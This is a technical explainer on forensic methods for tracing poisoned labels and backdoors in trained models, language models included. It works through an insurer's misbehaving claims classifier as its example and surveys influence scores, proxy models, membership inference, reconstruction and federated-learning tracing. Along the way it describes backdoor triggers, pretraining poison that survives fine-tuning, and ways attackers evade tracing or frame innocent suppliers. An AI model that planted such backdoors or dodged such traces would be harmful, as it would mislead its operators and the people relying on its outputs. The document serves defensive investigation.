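after $t$ steps, where $g$ is the example's gradient in that direction and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Take a learning rate of 0.01 and two directions, one steep ($h=10$) and one nearly flat ($h=0.1$). After one step, the shift is $0.01g$ in both, so a plain gradient product has the right proportions. After 100 steps, it is $0.1g$ in the steep direction and $0.95g$ in the flat one. The eventual shifts are $0.1g$ and $10g$, which are the proportions the inverse Hessian gives. In a real network the curvature also changes along the way, so neither method has to be accurate in between.

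On the image and text datasets, all the methods matched further training poorly, and Wei and colleagues concede that the scores there may not resemble it at all. They also compared the gradient methods with retraining from scratch on two of the tabular datasets and found almost no correlation, consistent with the mismatch Bae and colleagues reported.

Finding wrong labels is easier, at least when the scores come from further training itself. Wei and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels among the examples they tested and scored each example by one round of further training without it. A randomly chosen flipped label ranked above an unflipped one 99.5% of the time for the short texts, 75.8% for credit records and 62.7% for census records, though the flips were random, not chosen by an attacker.

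In the text data, the same two examples had the most influence on nearly every test case, which is another reason to compare the ranking with one for unrelated letters.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by measuring how training on the target case affects each training example, instead of the reverse. They train the final model briefly on the target case, once to lower its loss and once to raise it, and then compare each training example's loss under the two resulting models. The product of two gradients is the same in either order, so an example whose loss differs a lot between the two models should also have had a strong effect on the target case. The investigator can therefore rank the training examples without computing a separate gradient for each one.

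They tested the method on small language models. When they retrained one without the 20 to 100 passages the method ranked highest, the loss on four test sentences rose more than when they removed the passages chosen by competing methods. But a simple search for shared words was better at picking the single most influential Wikipedia passage. Like the ranking in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, the method's ranking ignores the sign of the change, which is a drawback when searching for poisoned labels.

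### Labels the model has fully absorbed

Scores from the final model are least reliable when the model has learned a false label thoroughly. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) demonstrates this with 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes, mixed into 10,000 pictures of frogs and airplanes. The trained networks classified every new zero as an airplane. The false labels were clearly responsible, but influence functions ranked pictures of frogs as the most influential.

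The networks had fitted the zeros so well that their loss on a zero was often thousands of times smaller than on an ordinary picture. The gradients for the zeros were therefore tiny too, as they are for closely fitted preference labels.

To address this, the paper divides each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. This improved every method the paper tested, by up to 25 times on a combined measure of precision and recall, and requires no checkpoints.

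Wei and colleagues found that rescaled gradients generally matched further training slightly less well than plain products did. The two results are compatible, because further training has the same weakness. If the model has fully learned a false label, training it for a few more rounds without that label may change it very little. So a close match to further training is not enough reason to choose a method for finding poison.

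Earlier checkpoints would help, as the TracIn results suggested. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that removing the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss also removed half of the 100 poisoned examples. This depended heavily on the checkpoint, because after long training the poisoned examples had low loss too. *f-INE* (2025) used 100 checkpoints to trace poison in a language model, and its scores were less useful with 60 or 80. An investigator with only the final model can't choose an earlier checkpoint.

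### Training a proxy when the weights are hidden

If the supplier provides the letters but keeps the weights secret, the insurer can't compute gradients on the real model. It can instead train a proxy model on the same letters and compute the scores on that. Zhang and colleagues studied five situations of this kind.

| What the investigator has besides the training set | Model used for the scores |
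|---|---|
| Architecture family and query access | Proxy from the same family, with or without distillation |
| Architecture family only | Proxy from the same family |
| Query access only | Proxy with a guessed architecture, with or without distillation |
| Neither | Proxy with a guessed architecture |
| Full design, but too little computing power to train | Untrained or pre-trained model |

Distillation trains the proxy to match the real model's output probabilities as well as to predict the labels. It requires query access that returns those probabilities.

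To evaluate a proxy, Zhang and colleagues retrained the real model on 50 random halves of the data and recorded its output on each test case. For each half, they summed the proxy's TRAK scores for the examples in that half. The correlation between these sums and the recorded outputs shows how well the proxy predicts the effect of changing the data. Even a proxy with the same design as the real model had a correlation well below 1, so its score is the fairest baseline for the other proxies.

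| Real model | Proxy | Size relative to real model | Correlation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, an image classifier | Same design | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| | Wider version | 1.57 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| | Narrower version | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| | Deeper version | 2.28 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
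| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| | Three-layer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.066 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 1 | 0.458 | 0.456 |
| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| GPT-2, a language model | Same design | 1 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| | TinyStories-GPT2 | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

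Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy from the same family as the real model works even if its size differs, but one from a different family fails. Distillation brought the proxies' outputs closer to the real model's but hardly changed the correlations. Two models can produce the same outputs with very different weights, and therefore different gradients, so query access can't make up for a wrong guess about the architecture.

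The detailed layout matters as well as the family. ResNet-18 belongs to the same family as ResNet-9 but scored lower than the plain convolutional network. The deeper version of ResNet-9 has about as many weights as ResNet-18 but scored nearly three times as high. Adding three layers to the music model also reduced its correlation by more than a third. Zhang and colleagues tried mismatched designs only for the image classifier, so the effect of guessing a language model's design wrong is still unknown.

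Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, changed only the width of their image classifiers, and the correlation fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 for proxies 1,000 times smaller. They also trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets. Models with 57 million weights responded to the choice of dataset much as models with 760 million did, though they took 175 times less computation to train. The smallest, with 40 million weights, were poor proxies on two question-answering tests. The language-model experiments replaced whole datasets, which is a much larger change than a few hundred false labels, and a small proxy might never learn the backdoor.

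The insurer should test whether its proxy marks the brake letter "routine" with the firm's name and "urgent" without it. If so, the cause is probably in the letters the insurer received. The insurer also has the proxy's training algorithm and every checkpoint, so it can run TracIn, remove the flagged letters and retrain. If the proxy handles the brake letter correctly, it may be too different from the supplier's model, or the cause may lie in data the supplier didn't provide.

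Even a successful test on the proxy is indirect evidence about the supplier's model. Zhang and colleagues point out that their correlation measures how a type of model responds to its data, not whether a proxy reproduces the scores of one particular trained model. But the insurer can also read the letters the proxy flags. If a letter about failed brakes is labeled "routine", anyone who reads it can see that the label is wrong.

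### Untrained models and fine-tuning access

Influence scores computed before training are also somewhat informative. Zhang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in sets of 1,000 images and computed self-influence on networks with random weights. Three of the four methods ranked flipped labels higher than chance, and TRAK did better when it averaged over more networks. For GPT-2, scores had a correlation of 0.182 when computed before fine-tuning and 0.161 when computed after.

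Scoring the letters with an untrained model takes little compute and could be a first pass. However, the scores would be the same whatever the supplier's model had learned, so they can't be used to explain why that model misbehaves.

Some providers hide the weights but let customers fine-tune the model. *Daunce* (2025) fine-tunes it many times, each time on a random part of the data, and records the loss on every example under each resulting model. A training example gets a high score if its loss and the loss on the target case rise and fall together. The provider must return losses or word probabilities for this to work.

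The researchers tried the method on OpenAI models that they fine-tuned on 5,000 quiz questions, 500 of which they poisoned by inserting the word "BlackMagic" and replacing the answer with a refusal. When a test question triggered the refusal, the highest-ranked training examples consistently included poisoned ones. The paper gives no precision or recall for this test, and a search for the repeated refusal would have found the same examples. In a separate test on images, the correlation with retraining followed roughly $0.16\,(1-e^{-0.085K})$ for $K$ extra models. Ten models would give 0.09 and thirty would give 0.15, close to the limit of 0.16, so there is little reason to train many more.

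### Poison from an earlier stage of training

The supplier may have fine-tuned another company's language model on claims letters. Poison in that model's original training data can survive the fine-tuning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data used to train language models from scratch. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the models were further trained as chatbots.

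The poison's effect may be much weaker in the final model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poison at the same rate made a model with 65 million weights choose the attacker's favoured answer 18.6 percentage points more often. After instruction tuning, the difference was 7.4 points. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, less than 15% of the effect remained after tuning.

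How much survives depends on the later data. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate the effect of removing an example $z$ from training step $s$ as

$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(z_{\text{target}},\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

where $\theta_T$ are the final weights and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the examples used at step $k$. Each later step multiplies the effect by another factor. With a learning rate of 0.01, later examples with a curvature of 10 in the relevant direction leave 0.5% of the effect after 50 steps. Examples with a curvature of 0.1 leave 95%. Honest letters about the repair firm could therefore wash out much of the old poison, while letters about storm damage might barely touch it.

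The standard influence formula uses only the final weights, so it gives two identical training examples the same score no matter when the model saw them. Wang and colleagues analysed a training run in which examples had the most influence during a brief period at the start and again towards the end. An investigator who has only the final model can't account for these differences in timing.

An investigator who also has the weights from before fine-tuning can do better, and these are easy to get if the supplier started from a published model. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, extended influence scores back through fine-tuning to the earlier data. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, adapted the idea to language models in which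 fine-tuning changes all the weights. Up to sign and scale, their score is

$$\nabla L(z_{\text{target}},\theta_{\text{ft}})^{\top}\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{\text{pt}})$$

where "pt" stands for the pre-trained model, "ft" for the fine-tuned one, and $\alpha$ for how strongly the formula ties the two sets of weights together. The older example's gradient comes from the older weights, so later training can't shrink it. The formula assumes that fine-tuning moved the weights only a little. In the two pairs of models that Bao and colleagues checked, the distance was at most 8% of the length of the original weights.

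They tested the score by tracing facts to the sentences that state them, using a model with 560 million weights. The new score beat the ordinary one when the damping was small and roughly matched it when the damping was large, but even the best results were far from perfect. In another case, a model wrongly answered that fortune cookies come from China. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article described a similar cookie from Japan, so it was relevant to the question but didn't support the model's answer.

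To use this score on the claims model, the insurer would need the text that the other company used to train the original model. The supplier may never have had a copy.

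## Searching when the training examples are missing

Computing an influence score requires the training example's own gradient, so a record that nobody can supply gets no score, however much damage it did. The investigator's next step depends on what is missing. The insurer might have some of the training letters, all of them without their labels, or only the model. For missing data, Zhang and colleagues point to membership inference, which tests whether a given example was in the training data. Other researchers try to reconstruct the data from the weights. In a poisoning case, these methods help most if they can recover the falsified label, and much less if they return only data resembling the clean part of the training set.

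### One record withheld

Suppose the trainer of the five-record model publishes the fitted weight, 0.286, and four of the records, but withholds the falsified one, (2, −1). The four published records all help with the target case, so ranking them by influence identifies no suspect record.

The investigator can still tell that training data is missing. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training records sum to zero. The four known gradients sum to −3.14, so the missing data must contribute +3.14. Refitting the model on the four records alone cuts the loss on the target case from 0.092 to 0.02, so the missing data also caused most of the error.

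But many records could have done this. If one record $(x, y)$ is missing, it only has to satisfy

$$(0.286x-y)\,x=3.14$$

For any input other than zero, some label solves this equation. If labels can only be 1 or −1, four records satisfy it. The correct label in this example is 1 for a positive input and −1 for a negative one.

| Possible missing record | Model's prediction | Gradient | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
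| (2, −1) | 0.571 | +3.14 | False |
| (−2, 1) | −0.571 | +3.14 | False |
| (5.5, 1) | 1.571 | +3.14 | Correct |
| (−5.5, −1) | −1.571 | +3.14 | Correct |

The record (5.5, 1) is an honest outlier. The model's prediction for it is too high, so training on it lowers the weight, as the false record does. Removing any one of the four candidates would leave the same known records and have the same effect on the target case, so the investigator can't tell poison from an honest outlier, even by retraining.

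At this weight, every correctly labelled record with an input between −3.5 and 3.5 has a gradient of zero or below. If the investigator knows from another source that all inputs lie in that range, the missing data must include a false label, however many records are missing. The mislabelled record could still be (2, −1) or (−2, 1).

A model with more weights gives the investigator more equations. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied an investigator who has every training record except one. They proved that for linear regression, logistic regression and related models, this investigator can recover the missing input and its label exactly, provided the model has an intercept (a constant added to every prediction) and training reached the minimum.

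With an intercept added to the five-record model, the investigator can recover both the input and the label of the missing record. Fitting all five records gives a slope of 1/3 and an intercept of −1/3. The errors on the four known records sum to −4/3, and the errors multiplied by the inputs sum to −8/3. Both totals must be zero over the full dataset, so the missing record has an error of 4/3 and a product of 8/3. Dividing 8/3 by 4/3 gives an input of 2. The model predicts 1/3 there, so the falsified label is 1/3 − 4/3 = −1.

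The method fails as soon as two records are missing. Adding (2, −1) and (4, 1) to the known records gives the same slope and intercept as adding (1, −1) and (5, 1), but the two pairs contain different false labels. The insurer could be missing thousands of letters. Since most trainers stop before the loss reaches its minimum, the insurer couldn't work out even the total contribution of the missing letters from the gradients of the known ones.

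For neural networks, Balle and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the missing image from the first network's weights. This worked on small image classifiers, but not when they didn't know the classifier's initial weights. They also reconstructed only the image, because they assumed that the label can be inferred from it, which isn't true of a poisoned label.

### Letters without their labels

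A supplier might hand over its training letters but not the labels, for example because it bought the labels from a service whose contract forbids sharing them. In the original five-record model, which has no intercept, correct labels on all five inputs would have produced a weight of 8/14, or 0.571. The actual weight is half that, so at least one label must be false. A single false label on either record at 2 or on the record at −2 would produce this weight, and so would false labels on both the records at −1 and 1.

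In *BLIA*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model's outputs reveal its training labels. In each of six datasets, they picked 2% of the training examples and flipped each label with a probability of one half, so these labels had no connection with the inputs. Their simpler method treats the answer the model favours as the training label. It recovered 98% of the labels for film reviews, but only 52% to 59% on the other five datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

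A second method reached 72% to 80% on the three image datasets, but it also uses the loss on each training example. Computing that loss requires the label, so an investigator without labels would not normally have it. The loss can also reveal the label. If the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.9 and the loss is 0.1, the label must be "urgent".

The insurer could submit each training letter to the model and read the letters whose answers look wrong. This would reveal any false label the model has memorised. A backdoor makes the results harder to interpret, because the model may answer "routine" for any letter that names the repair firm, whatever its training label. The answers would then reveal the trigger but not which letters introduced it.

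### Reconstructing examples from the weights

An investigator with no training data has to start from the model's weights. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) introduced a method for reconstructing training examples from the weights of certain classifiers. In theory, long training brings these weights close to a weighted sum of gradients from the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. The method starts with arbitrary inputs and adjusts them until their gradients can be combined to match the weights.

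The method can recover only examples near the decision boundary. Mislabeled examples might well be among them, since they are hard to fit. However, the search adjusts the inputs and keeps the labels the investigator assigned at the start, so a reconstructed example isn't independent evidence of its original label.

The reconstructed inputs may be wrong as well. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that the weights of a two-layer network don't determine a unique training set. Splitting an example into two on either side of it, or merging two similar examples with the same label, can produce a different training set for which the sum still matches the weights. If the real data leave some direction of the input space unused, the alternative examples can lie arbitrarily far from the real ones. In a test with 500 artificial examples, searches that started further from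 the real data produced worse reconstructions, even though they matched the weights almost as well.

As in the five-record model, outside knowledge helps. Knowing the valid range of pixel values, for instance, makes images easier to recover. But *Training Data Reconstruction* (2024) describes another problem with networks that fit their data almost perfectly. The loss on a well-fitted example has almost no gradient, so any example that the network classifies with near certainty satisfies the conditions for a minimum, whether or not it was in the training set. Even a realistic reconstruction may therefore not match any real example. If the insurer reconstructed a brake letter labelled "routine", the supplier could reasonably deny having trained on it.

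### Choosing stand-ins from public text

These reconstruction methods make small numerical adjustments to the inputs, which doesn't work for words. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, instead select existing text that would have had a similar effect on the model. Their method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, so the insurer could use it if the supplier had started from a published model and shared the final weights.

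1. The investigator collects a large pool of public text and has the fine-tuned model label every item.
2. They compute each item's gradient at the original weights and at several points on a straight line to the fine-tuned weights. These points substitute for the missing checkpoints. Using only the model's last layer keeps the computation manageable.
3. They pick items one at a time so that training on the whole selection would move the original weights toward the fine-tuned ones.

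Morris and colleagues selected 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 taken from Wikipedia, trained a new model on them and measured its accuracy on the original task. They compared the new model with one trained on random passages and with the original model, which was trained on 10,000 real examples.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News: topic of a news article | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
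| DBPedia: type of encyclopedia entry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB: sentiment of a film review | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The gains are large, but the selected passages aren't much like the real training data. On a measure of distance between text collections, random passages were 1.11 from the AG News training data and the selected ones were 1.07. Replacing the selection with real training examples lowered the distance to about 0.69. The random passages did fairly well on AG News, probably because they also had labels from the fine-tuned model.

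The choice of pool greatly affects accuracy. Accuracy on AG News was 82% when the pool contained other news articles from the same dataset, and 36% when it contained film reviews. Results also improved when Morris and colleagues put real training examples into the pool, and they suggest that the method might locate publicly available real examples. The method might therefore find the text of a poisoned letter.

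The method wouldn't find the letter's label, because the fine-tuned model supplies all the labels. In the five-record example, the model predicts 0.571 for an input of 2. If labels must be either 1 or −1, that prediction becomes 1, so the method would return the falsified record with its correct label. The insurer's model has learned the false pattern, so it would label a public letter about the repair firm "routine". That label would only repeat the behaviour the insurer has already seen. It wouldn't show what anyone entered in the supplier's data. If the pool has no letters naming the firm, the search won't reveal even this pattern.

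### Estimating the mixture of the data

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) recovers less detail, estimating only what share of the fine-tuning data came from each category. The method also uses the weights from before and after fine-tuning and interpolates between them. It needs labelled examples from the same source as the training data (2,500 in the paper's tests). At 15 points along the path between the two sets of weights, it measures how strongly training on each example would push the model toward the fine-tuned weights, then averages the results by category. A small network converts these averages into shares. To train this network, the investigator has to fine-tune more models on known mixtures.

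The estimated shares were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, two older language models. Guessing equal shares gave an average error of 15.4 points.

Huang and colleagues used the class labels as their categories, so the insurer could in principle estimate what share of the training letters had the label "routine". An attacker who falsified 20 of 5,000 labels would change that share by 0.4 percentage points, far less than the method's error. Relabelling a fifth of the letters might cause a visible change, but the insurer would need to know what the share should have been. In either case, the method can't recover any individual letter or label.

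### Testing a suspected public dataset

Membership inference is useful when the investigator already has some suspect data. Suppose the insurer finds a public collection of claims letters in which several urgent letters about the repair firm are falsely labeled "routine". The insurer then needs to find out whether the supplier trained on those labels. Most membership inference tests check whether the model's loss on a text is lower than expected for a text it hadn't seen, so the supplier's service would have to return probabilities, not just answers.

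Such tests are still weak for language models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public, using training texts matched with similar unseen texts. The best methods ranked a training text above an unseen one 68% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. One of these methods, among the oldest and simplest, compares the model's loss on a text with how far ordinary compression software can shrink it.

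The better methods averaged 90% on school mathematics problems with worked solutions and 62% on web pages. They averaged 50% on both academic papers and preference data, so the insurer probably couldn't use these tests to find out whether a particular set of votes had shaped its chatbot.

A test that is weak for one letter can be strong for a collection. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a 68% success rate means that the averages for used and unused texts are 0.66 standard deviations apart. With 100 texts of each kind, the standard error of that difference is about 0.14 standard deviations, so the gap would be more than four times the standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. At a 50% success rate the averages are the same, so testing more letters wouldn't help.

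This calculation depends on a fair comparison group. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two sets of texts, the success rates changed by up to 42 percentage points, sometimes upward and sometimes downward. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which methods that never used the model beat published membership tests on the same benchmarks. Those methods could succeed because the training texts and the comparison texts differed in other ways, such as date. The insurer would need letters of the same kind and period that the supplier hadn't used, and perhaps only the supplier knows which those are.

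Verdicts on single examples are less reliable still. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that retraining on the same examples in a different random order can flip a verdict. Examples seen early in training were also harder to detect, which would make poison from an earlier stage harder to find.

False labels may be easier to detect than other training data. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers with methods that use the label as well as the input. On CIFAR-100, the best method distinguished training images from unseen ones with 82% accuracy. When they randomly changed 10% of the training labels, accuracy rose to 87%, presumably because the network had to memorise the wrong labels. These figures cover all the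 training images, so they don't measure how well the method detected the mislabelled ones.

Chen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a pre-trained network left much weaker traces. On CIFAR-100, the best method reached 73% accuracy for the fine-tuned network, and most methods were close to chance. Even for networks trained from scratch, the best methods identified only about 9% of the training images with one false alarm allowed per thousand unseen images.

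An attacker's labels could be harder to detect than random ones. If a model confidently gives an image a random wrong label, it was probably trained on that image with that label, because nothing else would produce that answer. But a backdoored claims model also labels new letters about the repair firm "routine", so its confidence is weak evidence that any particular letter was in the training data. The insurer might do better to test the ordinary letters in the public collection and infer from the results whether the supplier used the whole set.

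If the test is positive, the insurer can compute influence scores for the letters in that collection, using the real model if it has the weights or a proxy model if it doesn't. The falsified labels can then appear in the ranking. The supplier may have relabelled the letters before training, though, and a test based on ordinary letters wouldn't detect that, so the insurer would still have to ask the supplier which labels it used.

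## Asking the trainer to run the trace

The insurer could also ask the supplier to run the trace. The supplier already has the training letters, their labels and the model, so it would need only the brake letter from the insurer. It could run the trace on its own computers without showing its data to anyone.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a tracing system designed for this kind of arrangement. The model's owner or a trusted third party runs the trace, starting from one observed error, as in Δ-Influence.

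### The report and the records

A usable report from the insurer contains:

- the letter exactly as the model received it, since a trigger may depend on spelling or layout
- the model's output, "routine", and its probability if the service returns one
- the output the insurer expected, "urgent"
- the version of the model, because the supplier has to compute gradients on the weights that made the error
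- the time of the request, so that the supplier can find it in its own logs

The insurer should add the version of the letter that the model marked urgent, which leaves out the firm's name. If it has to remove the customer's personal details first, it should run the edited letter through the model again to check that the error still occurs.

The supplier should reproduce the error before it accuses anybody. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes a tracing system for organisations that pool confidential data, and notes that a dishonest user could submit misleading reports to incriminate one of the data owners.

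To run the trace, the supplier needs the weights of that version and the exact letters and labels it trained on. Its current database may not be good enough, because staff who later corrected labels may have overwritten the false ones. Some methods also need checkpoints or gradients from the training run. If the supplier didn't record who set each label, the trace will produce a list of letters but won't show who labeled them.

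### Discarding the innocent data

Shan and colleagues first tried influence functions. Against a BadNet backdoor in CIFAR-10, precision and recall were below 69%. On ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. They blame the poor accuracy on the way poisoned examples hide one another, so their own method tests groups of examples:

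1. For every training example, compute the gradient that would make the model forget it, meaning that the model would give every class the same probability. The last layer of the network is enough for this.
2. Split the examples into two groups with similar gradients.
3. For each group, fine-tune a copy of the model to forget that group while still fitting all the other examples.
4. Compute each copy's loss on the target case, using the wrong answer as the label. If forgetting a group doesn't raise this loss, the error doesn't depend on that group, so discard it as innocent.
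5. Split the remaining examples again, and stop when no group can be discarded.

In the CIFAR-10 test, the loss on the attacker's answer started at 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. Forgetting an innocent group lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), and forgetting a poisoned group raised it to 6.91 (0.1%). Because the difference is so large, few groups are hard to classify.

| Attack and dataset | Training examples | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
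|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNet, ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan (a BadNet with an optimised trigger), faces | 2,622,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Backdoor in a malware detector | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

In a test with real eyeglasses as the trigger, the method missed 2.9% of the poisoned photographs, but these may have mattered little to the attack. Repeating the attack without them lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for leaving out the same number of poisoned photographs chosen at random.

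These results are far better than those of Δ-Influence. One likely reason is that the BadNet and Trojan attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, or 5,000 images in CIFAR-10, while Li and colleagues used 500. A larger group is probably easier to separate. The gap on Witches' Brew is harder to explain, so a supplier shouldn't assume it would get 99% precision on its own data.

An attacker who knows the method may also be able to defeat it. Rose and colleagues tested a related system that unlearns one data owner's examples at a time. It identified a single malicious owner every time in an ordinary BadNet attack, but only 22% of the time after they added random noise to the poisoned labels.

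The method can also indicate that an error did not come from poisoning. If making the model forget either of the first two groups affects the error, Shan and colleagues treat it as an ordinary mistake, and in their tests this check raised no false alarms. In the insurer's case, though, the check might not recognize an innocent error. If nearly every honest letter naming the repair firm was routine, the error would depend on those letters just as it would on poisoned ones.

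Shan and colleagues also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone crafts an input that leads the trace to an innocent data supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

### Tracing the participants in joint training

Suppose 100 insurers jointly train a claims model without sharing their letters. The coordinating server can't score the letters because it never sees them, but it can score the update that each insurer sends in each round of training.

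Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, describe a system called FLForensics that does this. They presented it at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. The server saves the shared model and all the updates every ten rounds. When somebody reports an error, it gives each participant $i$ the score

$$s_i=-\sum_t \alpha_t\,\nabla L(z_{\text{target}},\theta_t)^{\top}g_{i,t}$$

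where $\theta_t$ are the shared weights in saved round $t$, $g_{i,t}$ is the participant's update and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. The label of the target case is the wrong answer, so a positive score means that the participant's updates made the error more likely. This is TracIn with a participant's whole update in place of one example's gradient.

An honest insurer whose letters are nearly all routine would also get a high score, because its updates push the model towards "routine" for everything. The server therefore computes a second score, $s_i'$, using an unrelated input, such as random words, labelled with the same wrong answer. The honest insurer scores high on both inputs, while an attacker scores high mainly on the original input.

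The server then groups participants with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average $s_i$ is positive. It flags a kept group if that group's ratio of $s'$ to $s$ is no higher than the ratio for all the kept groups combined. Suppose 20 attackers average 4 on the first score and 0.4 on the second, while 10 honest insurers average 2 on both. The attackers' ratio is 0.1 and the honest insurers' is 1. The combined ratio is 28/100, or 0.28, so the server flags only the attackers.

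A server that used this rule alone would accuse somebody even after an ordinary mistake, and could do real harm to an honest participant. This is because the combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group must fall at or below it. Jia and colleagues suggest a separate check, which treats the error as ordinary if every remaining group has a ratio between 0.2 and 5. The check correctly classified 96% of 50 attack inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary errors.

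In the main experiments, a fifth of the participants were malicious. FLForensics classified every participant correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack. In the other four, it wrongly flagged at most 4% of the honest participants and missed at most 12.5% of the malicious ones. Without the second score, it wrongly flagged at least 11% of the honest participants on CIFAR-10.

Storage would be a problem for large models. The CIFAR-10 test used a very small network, and 150 checkpoints with 100 participants took 15 gigabytes, or about one megabyte per saved update. For a model with a billion weights, at four bytes each, the same records would take about 60 terabytes. Keeping only ten checkpoints would reduce that to about 4 terabytes. In the CIFAR-10 test, the trace caught every attacker with ten checkpoints, but it also accused 3.8% of the honest participants.

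Attackers can evade the trace by attacking less often. When malicious participants attacked in each round with a probability of 20%, FLForensics missed 35% of them, but the attack success rate also fell from 68% to 20%. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to choose between evading the trace and succeeding. However, a 20% success rate might be enough for someone who wants a few complaints about a repair firm to disappear.

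The method also works for a single trainer if it treats each training example as a participant. Jia and colleagues tested this on 20,431 images in which some classes were much more common than others and the attacker's label belonged to a common class. With 10% of the images poisoned, the method of Shan and colleagues found all the poison but also flagged 18.9% of the clean images, for a precision of about 37%. FLForensics flagged 0.8% of the clean images, for a precision of about 93%. If most of the supplier's training letters are routine, its data are unbalanced in the same way.

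### Saving gradients during training

A supplier that saved nothing during training has to recompute every gradient when a complaint arrives. Training already computes the values needed for each example's gradient, then discards them. The software presented in *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) captures these values in each layer, compresses them much as TRAK does, and stores the result with the name of the source file. It also collects the curvature measurements that methods like EK-FAC need. The supplier can then score a new target case without another pass through the training data.

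Traceprop added 2.6% to the time needed to fine-tune a language model with a billion weights, while LogIX, an existing tool, added 10.7%. With 6.9 billion weights, Traceprop added 11.3% and LogIX added 27.0%. These were short LoRA runs on a single graphics processor, so the overhead in a large training run is unknown. A simpler version of Traceprop, which covers only the last part of the network and omits the curvature, added about 1% or less on four models. It took up 2 kilobytes per example, or 10 megabytes for 5,000 letters and 2 gigabytes for a million.

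Saved gradients make a trace faster but no more accurate. In a test on mislabelled examples, self-influence ranked a wrong label above a correct one 79% of the time. Gradient length alone did equally well, and correcting for curvature lowered the figure to 78%. For a planted backdoor, comparing the network's internal representations worked better than any of the gradient scores.

Saved gradients can also remain after the data is deleted. Rose and colleagues store compressed gradients partly because privacy rules may oblige data owners to delete their examples after training. After such a deletion, a supplier could still trace the error to a source, but nobody could read the letter to confirm that its label was false.

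### Checking the supplier's answer

If the supplier replies that it found nothing, or that it found and dismissed one careless rater, the insurer has some reason to doubt the reply. The supplier may have deleted the relevant letters. It may be at fault, for example because it ignored earlier warnings, and an honest answer could expose it to a claim for damages. It may also give only part of the answer because it owes confidentiality to its raters or to a labelling service.

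The insurer can partly check the trace by asking for a repaired model. If the supplier removes the flagged labels and retrains, the insurer can test the new model on letters it has never sent. But the supplier could get the same result by leaving the false labels in place and adding correct letters about the repair firm, so a repaired model doesn't prove that the supplier ran the trace honestly.

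A stronger check requires the supplier to commit to its data before training. The supplier computes a hash of each record, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. It combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until only one hash is left, called the Merkle root, which it gives to the insurer. Later, the supplier can produce any one of 5,000 letters with at most 13 other hashes, and the insurer can recompute the root to confirm that the letter was in the original set. Each hash has to cover the label and its source as well as the text, or the supplier could change a label afterwards undetected.

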